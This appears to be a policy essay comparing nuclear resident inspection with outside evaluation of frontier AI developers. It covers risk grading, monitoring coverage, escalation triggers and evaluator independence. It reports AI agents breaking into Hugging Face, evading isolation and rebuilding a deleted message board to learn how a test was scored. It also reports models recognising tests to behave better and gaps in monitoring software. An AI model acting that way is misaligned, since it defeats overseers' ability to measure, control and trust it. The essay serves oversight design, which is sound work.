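| Right of entry | Federal regulation | Anthropic's voluntary commitment | An agreement for each pilot |
| Scope | Anything at the plant that bears on safety | Models, safety practices and risk management | One subject each |
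| Permanence | As long as the plant operates | Ongoing | Six weeks and four months |
| Publication | The NRC publishes inspection reports but withholds security details | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions | The assessors publish; OpenAI can request redactions and restricts some subjects |
| Power behind the findings | More inspection, orders and shutdown | Publicity | Publicity and an appeal to a board committee |

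METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the NRC's in scope and permanence. Apollo Research's team at OpenAI has six people, while many nuclear plants have only two resident inspectors. If all six work full time, they will supply 24 person-months of work, as much as two residents supply in a year. Unlike Apollo's team, the residents are still there the following year and can check whether the company fixed what they found.

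The evaluators can run tests themselves, whereas a resident inspector only watches others run them. METR's employee, for example, attacked Anthropic's monitoring software to see whether it would fail. A government inspector of AI companies should be able to do the same, because nobody can judge such a system just by looking at it.

Evaluators can publish criticism of a company in their own words and tell readers what it withheld, while a resident inspector writes for the agency and many everyday observations never reach the public. But an NRC licensee cannot decide which of the agency's findings are too sensitive to publish. The restriction on Transluce is the most serious, because the public has no other way to get results about internal-only models.

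The arrangement's weakest point is the right of entry. A nuclear licensee has to admit resident inspectors however badly they get on, but no law obliges Anthropic to keep METR. A company under pressure from investors or a competitor might decide that the assessors were too much of a distraction. Evaluators who know this may also hesitate to write a damaging report, although METR's November reviews show that they do not always hold back.

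The evaluators also have nothing like the Action Matrix, so they have to rely on publicity and persuasion, which are most likely to work when the company agrees that there is a problem and can fix it easily. If METR concluded that a training run was too dangerous to continue and Anthropic disagreed, METR could only publish its opinion, with whatever redactions Anthropic required. US meat inspectors have much more power. Slaughter for human food is illegal unless a federal inspector is present, so a plant has to stop work if the inspector leaves, whereas Anthropic could keep training its models if METR's team left.

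## Whether AI developers could be graded and escalated in the same way

The NRC can tie its response to colour ratings because engineers agree on a measure of risk, many similar plants have decades of records, and the equipment changes slowly. Operators who are in doubt can also shut the reactor down. Few of these conditions hold in AI development, so a regulator could not grade developers by overall risk. It could grade something narrower, such as whether a company's safeguards work.

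### What the reactor grades rest on

Core damage frequency lets the NRC compare a broken pump with a bad procedure in the same unit. AI developers have no such unit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates risks in words. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about "very unlikely", and says safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. In a reactor's risk model, an analyst would multiply the chance of the fault by the chance that the safeguards fail. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1 to 5 per cent, and the safeguards fail 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The combined chance is then between

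0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 and 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02

The higher figure is ten times the lower one, a gap as wide as one of the NRC's colour bands.

Better arithmetic would not solve this. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She considers the companies' claims about this risk too imprecise to verify or disprove.

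The NRC also had a whole fleet of plants to compare, so it could set the first threshold for unplanned shutdowns at a level that about 95 per cent of them would meet. The US has only five to ten frontier AI developers, which is too few to establish what is normal, because one unusual company is 10 to 20 per cent of the industry. The closest comparison is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to share details of their methods privately, so according to Cotra they learn about each other's methods mainly from what they publish.

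Operating records are just as thin. Suppose ten companies went three years without a catastrophe, which makes 30 company-years. If the true rate were 1 in 10 per company per year, the chance of such a clean record would be

(1 − 0.1)^30 ≈ 0.04

or 4 per cent. The record would therefore be good evidence against rates above 1 in 10, but it would not tell a regulator whether the rate was 1 in 50 or 1 in a million. Laboratory tests can fill some of the gap, but models outgrow them. *Reading It For The Cybers*, a blogger's commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, which means that they can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

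Last year's failure rate is a fair guide to this year's for a valve, but not for software that monitors AI agents. Software that caught nine out of ten attempts by one model to break the rules might catch far fewer by that model's successor. Anthropic says its own assessment is limited because models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It also changed its threshold for automated AI research between its first two risk reports, which makes the ratings harder to compare.

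AI developers can stop a training run or switch off their agents, which is something like shutting down a reactor. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training after the incidents of 2026. But stopping a run does nothing about a model that a thief has already copied. A company that uses AI to monitor other AI also has to keep the monitoring AI running, much as a reactor needs its pumps after the chain reaction stops. Its competitors can also continue training. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes Anthropic's call for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Without such a mechanism, a regulator that halts a dangerous run at one company still cannot put the whole industry into a safe state.

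### How much an overall rating can bear

A regulator with no unit for measuring risk might instead ask experts for an overall judgement. METR has made several such judgements about Anthropic, and they show how uncertain these judgements are.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than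 the public evidence implied.

This was a fairly light review. METR did not yet have employee-like access, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their doubts came from reading the company's own case for a low rating. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions.

How long a good rating is likely to last depends on the reason for it. A plant that is green because its pumps work will probably still be green next quarter, but a developer whose risk is low because its models cannot yet do much harm may become riskier when it trains a more capable one. Anthropic's own rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" in its first risk report to "low" in its second.

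METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on a different risk, that models might automate research and so cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, which included a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in the survey as a no.

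A regulator should grade the strength of the evidence separately from the final rating, and treat weak evidence as a reason to inspect more even when the best guess is reassuring. A regulator that recorded only the final rating would have entered "low" or "very low" each time. The NRC keeps a plant green until someone finds a problem, which is more reasonable for equipment whose failures engineers understand well.

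Cotra thinks outsiders should spend less effort on verifying companies' claims and more on producing evidence, as scientists do when they investigate an open question. Her position challenges any grading system at this stage. She is probably right about the overall risk of losing control of AI, but an inspector can already check some narrower facts, such as how many of a company's agents ran without monitoring last month. Those facts are also evidence about the overall risk.

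### What a regulator could count

Candidate indicators describe harm that has occurred, the condition of a company's safeguards, or the company's exposure, meaning how much it relies on AI to do its research.

| Group | Indicator | Who could verify it | Ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Serious incidents, such as a break-in by the company's agents | Victims, and inspectors who search the company's records | Stop searching old records; call an incident a testing error |
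| Safeguards | Share of internal model use under monitoring | Inspectors who compare monitoring records with computing records | Leave some use out of the total |
| Safeguards | Share of planted attacks that the monitors catch | An outside team that designs the attacks | Tune the monitors to familiar attacks |
| Safeguards | Serious fixes past their deadline | Inspectors with access to the fault log | Set distant deadlines; downgrade faults |
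| Exposure | Share of AI research that AI leads | Evaluators who sample projects and interview researchers | Have a person nominally lead the work |
| Exposure | How much AI speeds up research | Analysts with test results, staffing figures and computing records | Choose the tests that give the answer the company wants |

Incident counts are the easiest measure to explain, but they warn of problems later than the other measures do. They also vary by chance. A company that averages one serious incident a year will report none in about 78 per cent of quarters. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic had no incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. If so, a count of zero at Anthropic and one at OpenAI would be poor evidence of which company was safer.

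Counting incidents also rewards a company for not looking for them. Anthropic discovered its models' unauthorized access to outside systems only by searching its old test records, and without that search it would have reported nothing. A regulator should therefore go easier on incidents that a company finds and reports itself, as the NRC now does with some white findings. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also identify sorting those reports by importance as one of the main choices in implementing the law.

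Safeguard indicators can give a warning before anyone gets hurt. The most useful would probably be the share of internal model use that is monitored, but this depends on what the company counts as use. In METR's March trial, Anthropic's monitoring software covered only traffic with the right label. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions in a day and 50,000 lack the label. If the software calculates its own score, it will report 100 per cent coverage because it counts only the 950,000 labelled actions, when the true figure is 95 per cent. Inspectors would need a total from another source, such as the records of the computers that run the models.

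Coverage also has to be combined with a measure of how well the monitors work:

chance of catching misbehaviour = share under monitoring × chance that the monitors notice it

If monitors cover 95 per cent of actions but flag only 60 per cent of the misbehaviour among them, the company catches 57 per cent of all misbehaviour. Outside testers can estimate the share flagged by planting misbehaviour and counting how much the monitors catch. METR found gaps when it tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents.

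Some lapses would make good inspection findings even without a number attached. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several that Anthropic disclosed in August. In one, agents had unrestricted, unmonitored access to sensitive resources. In another, training put pressure on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, which could teach the model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers (automatic filters) that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. An inspector could treat these lapses much as the NRC treats a bad maintenance procedure, by asking whether the company fell short of its own standard, whether it could have foreseen the problem, how long the lapse lasted and what the model could reach in that time.

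Exposure is harder to measure, because code is easy to count but more of it does not necessarily mean faster research. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code going into the company's products, but the real gain in productivity was unclear.

METR tried to measure the research itself. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's test results, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the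 tests, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. AP (2026) reported the central finding, a doubling in the pace of development in a year, but left out the range.

If a law required a stronger response once AI had doubled the speed of research, that range would fall on both sides of the line. There has already been a small dispute of this kind. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of its report called it plausible that the company had passed that point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Licensees and the NRC argue over colours near a boundary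 for the same reason, but they can agree on what they are measuring.

Government has little of this information yet. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). That would be a sensible start. A high figure for such use is not a fault in itself, and penalizing it would encourage companies to hide it. The best use of the figure would be to decide how strong a company's safeguards need to be.

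### Models that recognize a test

A pump works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. An AI model may not. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks, but recognizes 80 per cent of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its misbehaviour rate in testing will be

0.01 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.002

or 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the real rate. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real work but recognizes 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.05 per cent. The indicator has improved fourfold and the model has not improved at all.

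In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that the model's ability to recognize tests might have weakened the results of the company's alignment tests. Anthropic accepts in its August report that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Cotra adds that models could be doing well on alignment tests simply because training taught them to.

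The reactor system offers no remedy for models that recognize a test and behave better during it, because no nuclear indicator has this problem. Inspectors could rely less on staged tests and more on records of what models did during ordinary internal work, where there is no test to recognize. This would not help with a model that behaves well only when it expects someone to read the records. Bad results from staged tests are still useful, because a model that misbehaves in a test has clearly failed it. A regulator could therefore escalate its response after a bad result, but should not reduce it because of good results alone.

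### From 1 per cent to 26 per cent in two quarters

Anthropic estimated that Claude led less than 1 per cent of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. The estimate is uncertain because it relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models and depends on what it means to "lead" a task. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the August figure among a critic's complaints, to which Dario Amodei replied that such things were ordinary business. Even a rise half as large would be too fast for a system that depends on quarterly reports.

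If the share grew at a steady rate from 1 per cent at the end of February to 26 per cent at the end of August, it doubled about every five and a half weeks and stood at about 5 per cent at the end of May. A regulator with a threshold of 10 per cent would have seen half that figure in the May report and 26 per cent in the next one. The company would have passed the threshold in early July, and the regulator would have found out more than seven weeks later.

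Using the NRC's method of calculation would make this worse. Its indicator for unplanned shutdowns covers the last four quarters, so one bad month does not dominate the result. At the same growth rate, a four-quarter average of Claude's share would have been about 8 per cent in August, still below the threshold.

One remedy is to make companies report within days of crossing a threshold, instead of at the end of the quarter. Another is to set the threshold below the level considered dangerous. If a figure can grow fivefold between reports, and the regulator thinks 50 per cent would be dangerous without better safeguards, the regulator has to act at 10 per cent to be sure of acting in time.

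Thresholds for safeguards also need to tighten as exposure grows. Suppose a company monitors 90 per cent of its AI-led research throughout the period. An indicator with a fixed threshold of 90 per cent would stay green, even though the share of all the company's research that AI leads without monitoring would rise 26-fold, from 0.1 per cent to 2.6 per cent. To keep that share at 0.1 per cent in August, the company would have to monitor 99.6 per cent of its AI-led research.

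### Grading the Hugging Face break-in

The following example uses the NRC's colours as grades. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation that August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

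The first possible scale is based on harm, with red for deaths or enormous losses and white for limited damage to one organization. The break-in at Hugging Face would be white if the damage was limited in this way. OpenAI would analyse the cause, inspectors would review the analysis, and training could continue in the meantime.

A scale based on safeguards gives a very different answer.

| Safeguard | What happened |
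|---|---|
| Isolation of each agent | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages |
| Limits on network access | Agents got around them and reached another company's systems |
| Detection | Engineers saw unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until July |
| Recovery | OpenAI erased the message board, and the agents made a new one within days of the tests restarting |

If each of these four safeguards failed independently one time in ten, all four would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. The safeguards were much more likely weaker than that, or shared a cause of failure. The same capable models were working against each of them, much as one flood can disable several pumps. Once all four had failed, the outcome depended largely on what the agents were trying to do, which makes the incident red on this scale.

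A red grade would mean halting the evaluation and any similar training until inspectors had verified that the isolation worked. They would also examine OpenAI's controls as a whole, and the regulator would tell other developers to search their own records for similar behaviour. If engineers had been required to report the unauthorized traffic they noticed in May, a regulator grading by safeguards could have stepped in then, whereas one grading by harm would have had nothing to grade until the break-in.

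OpenAI could fairly object that this happened in a test of hacking ability, and that agents doing ordinary work might never have tried anything similar. The incident is therefore a poor measure of how often its models misbehave. The objection does less to excuse the safeguards, because a company needs them most when its models are practising attacks on computers. A better comparison is the corroded lid at Davis-Besse, which had harmed nobody but was close to giving way.

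The NRC's timetable would be much too slow for such a case. If a regulator took 255 days from the July audit, as the NRC allows for a final colour, it would issue its grade in March or April 2027. OpenAI would probably have replaced the models involved by then. An AI regulator would have to act on a provisional grade within days and settle the final one later.

### A possible table of triggers

The NRC's five columns run from baseline inspection to shutdown. A version for AI developers could have four levels, whose triggers would depend mainly on safeguards. The numbers here are only examples.

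| Level | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safeguards are within their limits, and inspectors can check the evidence | Routine supervision |
| 2 | Monitoring covers less than 99 per cent of internal agent use, or a serious fix is 30 days late | More inspection, and a written explanation within two weeks |
| 3 | Agents get past a safeguard, or the company cannot show that an indicator is accurate | Limits on what the agents can reach until inspectors have checked the repair |
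| 4 | Agents get past several safeguards, or past the same one again after a repair | A halt in the affected training and in internal use of the model until the regulator approves a restart |

Under this table, OpenAI would have entered Level 3 in May for the unauthorized traffic and Level 4 once the agents rebuilt their message board. Level 3 also covers missing evidence, so a company that could not explain its monitoring figures would face restrictions. This would give companies a reason to keep good records.

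Fixed triggers protect against the hesitation that kept troubled plants off the NRC's old Watch List. They also make it harder for companies to loosen their own limits. Nathan Calvin, the critic whose list Mowshowitz reproduces, complained that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that a separate compliance framework contained nothing binding on internal deployment. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic may be right that its old rules had become impractical, but a company under competitive pressure will always want flexibility most when it is close to a limit.

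The argument against fixed triggers is that nobody knows enough to set them. Schuett and colleagues note that specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They would make most requirements more specific only as regulators learn more. Singer and colleagues describe a wider dilemma in which a government that acts too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

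How far to rely on fixed triggers should depend on what a mistake would cost. An unnecessary inspection wastes some staff time, so the trigger for Level 2 can be automatic and sensitive. A needless halt could cost a company weeks of work. Suppose a regulator checks ten companies every week, and its trigger for a halt goes off by mistake in 1 per cent of checks. That would cause

10 × 52 × 0.01 ≈ 5

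needless halts a year, and the industry would soon have a strong case for scrapping the trigger. At 0.1 per cent there would be about one every two years, which might be tolerable. Few statistical indicators of AI risk are anywhere near that reliable, so the trigger for a halt should be something inspectors can observe directly, such as agents getting past several safeguards. Officials could still depart from the table, in either direction, if they published their reasons as the NRC does.

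The repair deadlines in reactor licences are a simpler fixed trigger than the Action Matrix. A licence for an AI developer could likewise require it to stop a group of agents if their monitoring has been down for four hours. The company's own staff would apply the rule, and inspectors would check the logs to confirm that they did. Nobody would need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, agree on a colour or wait for a quarterly report.

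Such a rule covers only safeguards that someone has thought to list. In the spring of 2026, probably nobody would have listed the agents' message board. For dangers like this, the regulator still needs inspectors who can recognize something odd and an official with the legal power to act on it at once. AB 1's section on emergency shutdown might provide that power.

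## Independence, expertise and security when inspectors work inside a company

An inspector who works inside a company for months learns things that a visitor would miss, but also comes under more influence from the company. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the interests of the firms they oversee. Inspectors may hope for a job or a payment from the company, or they may grow to like and trust the people they see every day. They can also lose their independence when political superiors in their own government want a certain answer. These pressures need different safeguards. For example, limiting an inspector's years at one site does not stop a politician from suppressing a report.

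### The hope of a job or a payment

The NRC bans certain employees, their spouses and their minor children from owning securities in nuclear companies on a published list. The agency's inspector general reported that 11 employees had recently admitted to owning prohibited securities (NRC OIG, 2025). The investigations completed by then found no evidence that these employees had worked substantially on matters involving the companies, and the NRC made them sell the securities.

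Under NRC ethics guidance, an inspector's impartiality is also open to question if he worked for the licensee within the past year or if his brother is one of its officers. Federal law requires an official who is negotiating for a job with a company to stay out of decisions that affect it, and requires a senior bank examiner to wait a year before joining a bank he was responsible for.

The best evidence on how money affects inspectors' reports comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required polluting factories to have a yearly audit by a private firm, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly moved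 about half of 473 factories to a new arrangement, in which auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so incompetence cannot explain the false reports. But the experiment introduced the new fee, random assignments and repeated measurements together, so it is hard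 to say how much each contributed to the improvement.

The NRC gets most of its money from the companies it oversees, because the law requires it to recover its budget through fees as far as practicable. The source of this money matters less because licensees don't control it. They can't choose their inspectors or stop paying after a bad finding.

The evidence on whether the prospect of industry jobs makes inspectors lenient is more mixed. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of US bank regulators and found that more of them left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, we would expect fewer to leave at those times. An inspector can also impress a future employer by being strict and knowing the rules well.

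### Sympathy that grows from daily contact

The NRC has mainly relied on a limit on how long resident inspectors can stay at one plant to keep them from becoming too sympathetic to the company they inspect. It has raised that limit three times.

| Year | Longest stay | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 3 years | To keep residents objective |
| 1981 | 5 years | Moving cost residents money and made them hard to keep; the NRC had seen no problem with objectivity |
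| 1998 | 7 years | A trial meant to save $1.75 million in moving costs |
| 2025 | 10 years | The posts were still hard to fill |

*Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) gives most of this history. The NRC commissioners approved the ten-year limit in September 2025. Hanson supported it in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) because having to move every seven years put people off the job. Neither his comments nor the commissioners' decision mentioned objectivity. The commissioners asked the staff to check later how the change affected recruitment and retention, so the NRC may never learn whether longer stays make inspectors less objective.

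The limit is also less strict than it looks. Since 2024, senior managers have been able to send a resident back to the same plant for another tour, even without a break. The NRC's inspector general investigated a complaint about an inspector who became a resident at a facility next to one where he or she had already served. Both facilities had the same owner, and between the two tours the inspector had spent several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving that owner. The investigation found no breach of policy, but it found the NRC's guidance on objectivity inconsistent.

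Other rules cover residents' social lives. Under the NRC's *Conduct of Employees* (2025), they should not go to a licensee's private parties or buy or rent a house from it, and they should not normally accept lifts to work from it. They may buy a house from one of its employees at the market price, and they may join a coffee club at the plant. They may also carry out routine inspections of a neighbour's work, but they need advice before making a critical evaluation of that work. These rules are a reasonable compromise for a small town where the plant employs many of the residents' neighbours.

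The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from both "partiality and antagonism". Supervisors must watch each inspector at work at least once a year, if practicable, and record a judgement of their objectivity. Resident inspectors also spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. Managers ask licensees for their opinion of the inspectors, which can reveal that an inspector is bullying staff but also lets a company complain about one who is merely strict.

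Supervisors can confuse objectivity with loyalty. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation* reproduces an early NRC checklist that counted support for the agency's final decisions as a sign of objectivity. Under that checklist, the senior inspector who wanted to shut down Millstone in 1993 could have been rated less objective for disagreeing with the agency, even though the inspector was right.

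### Whether familiarity makes inspectors lenient

In 1983, GAO argued against forcing resident inspectors to move. The NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem among residents, although GAO noted that the tests for it were limited. The NRC had suspended one inspector for 30 days for accepting free tickets from a utility employee, but he was based at a regional office, not a plant. Canada had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and its regulator had not identified any who lost their objectivity. More recently, the NRC asked other US agencies that station staff at sites about objectivity, and none was concerned. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board dropped its limit on tours in 2022.

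This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an agency that hardly measures its inspectors' sympathy for the companies they inspect is unlikely to find much of it. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) did measure the effect of familiarity, using nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had personally audited before, and when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

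Any improvement after a factory's first audit would not by itself explain why it mattered whether the same auditor came back. Still, the auditors were not assigned to factories at random. They also made short visits, so the effect may differ in size for a resident inspector who is at the plant every day.

GAO returned to the subject in *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report on bank examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The office had policies to reduce the risk of capture, but GAO found weaknesses in how it documented examiners' decisions and handled conflicts of interest. GAO assessed these safeguards and did not measure how lenient the examiners were. Its concern about records applies to any inspector, because nobody can review a decision to drop a finding if the inspector didn't record the reason.

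The NRC's clearest recent case of industry influence involved managers, who aren't covered by limits on how long inspectors can stay at a plant. In August 2019, industry representatives at a private meeting asked the agency to halt its experiments on high-energy arc faults, a kind of electrical explosion. An NRC manager stopped the experiments the same day, which made about $437,000 of work unusable. The NRC later ran the experiments under essentially the same procedures, and repeating the work cost about $377,000.

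The manager had agreed with the industry that the procedures were inadequate, so this may have been an honest judgement. But the NRC's later use of the same procedures suggests the objection was weak. NRC OIG's *Audit of the NRC's Drop-In Meeting Policies and Procedures* (2022) found that the agency had little guidance for such informal meetings and relied too heavily on individual employees to handle them properly.

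### Pay, careers and access at AI companies

AI companies can offer inspectors far more money than a nuclear utility can. In 2025, the general federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 a year. That December, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, more than seven times that cap, not counting salary. Even an official who had to wait a year before joining a company would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. Charities that evaluate models can pay more than the government, but they can't offer valuable shares.

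Few people understand how companies train frontier models, and most of them learned it at one of the five to ten companies that do it. Evaluators and the companies they assess therefore recruit from each other. A regulator that refused to hire anyone with recent industry experience would lose many of the people best able to spot a problem. It could instead ask inspectors to disclose any work for a developer in the past four years, and keep them from inspecting a former employer for the first year.

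Private evaluators work inside a company by invitation, so they may also soften a conclusion to protect their access, even if nobody at the company asks them to. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small organizations that could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

The Gujarat experiment suggests a remedy in which developers pay a compulsory levy into a common fund, and a public body assigns the evaluators and sends a second team to repeat some of their work. This would probably need a law, because a company could leave a voluntary fund after a bad report. Repeating the work would also be harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions. A second team could reread the same transcripts or plant the same attacks, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is misaligned.

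AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would assess the risks and lose money if they underestimated them, unlike an auditor in Gujarat who gave a factory a falsely favorable report. But insurers can't lose more than they own, so they would have little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt them from one ten times worse. Those larger disasters are a main reason for overseeing frontier AI.

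Evaluators can also be biased against companies. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that the overlap between evaluation groups and the AI safety policy world creates visible conflicts of interest. An organization whose funders fear a catastrophe might feel pressure to find alarming results. METR has at least resisted any such pressure in its reviews of Anthropic, where its best guess agreed with the company's low ratings of several risks.

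### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter covers the most direct forms of financial control, such as ownership or making payment depend on the findings. The signatories admit that their conditions are incomplete and want others to standardize and enforce them. They cite AEF-1, a longer standard from the Forum, as an example. Several signatories run or work for evaluation groups, so evaluators are partly writing their own rules, though many of the other signatories are academics.

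In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its test is whether any staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, so it misses jobs that have just ended or may be about to start. He compares the standard with conflict-of-interest rules in science and medicine and gives examples from recent evaluations.

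| Possible conflict | His example | A stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recent job | A researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI | The journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months |
| Past consulting | A former OpenAI consultant co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated an OpenAI model | The same |
| Possible future job | An evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic | US officials must withdraw from such cases |
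| Competitor's stake | Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI | Two US heart associations let a panel member with a tie to a competitor join the discussion but not vote on the affected advice |

None of these examples shows that a conflict changed a result. METR did not hide the job talks, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures of them. The checklist answer was still "No" because the evaluator did not yet work for Anthropic. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake. The public announcements do not indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

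Bak-Coleman is right that the questions are too narrow, and the Forum could easily fix this by asking about the past four years and about any talks about a job. An evaluator who starts such talks should leave the assessment. Two of his other complaints would be harder to resolve. He argues that AEF-1 cannot address evaluators' hopes of future access, and that it allows evaluators' donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

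Anthropic's published terms for METR rule out a veto and let METR comment on redactions. These terms do more to protect the evaluators' conclusions than to screen the evaluators. Readers can therefore learn about some kinds of pressure on a finished report, but they would not learn if an evaluator avoided a question because a job or the next visit might depend on it.

### Pressure from political superiors

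Congress tried to protect the NRC from political pressure by giving the commission's five seats fixed terms and letting no party hold more than three. President Trump weakened that protection in 2025. An executive order in February required independent agencies to send their major regulations to the White House for review. In May, Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to rewrite many of its rules and to revise the Reactor Oversight Process. In June, Trump dismissed Hanson the day after Hanson signed his vote on resident inspectors' tours. Nothing suggests that the vote was the reason, but the dismissal showed that a fixed term did little to stop a president from removing a commissioner.

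The NRC cited the order and a 2024 act of Congress as reasons for the review that led to the 2026 cut in baseline inspection. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Proposes Reactor Oversight Process Enhancement* (2025) described an earlier set of changes to the ROP as partly a response to the order.

An elected government may decide how much inspection the country needs, and in this case Congress had also asked for improvements. A White House official pressing the NRC to change a yellow finding to green would be much worse, though there is no evidence that this has happened. The NRC's published criteria and votes would make such interference easier to detect but would not prevent it.

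The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department and has much less protection. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help run the centre.

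ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that a White House office had begun informally supervising the centre, CAISSI. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report to that office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

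Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It needs the money, because its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. At $500,000 a person, the whole budget would pay for 20 supervisors, enough for a team at one company.

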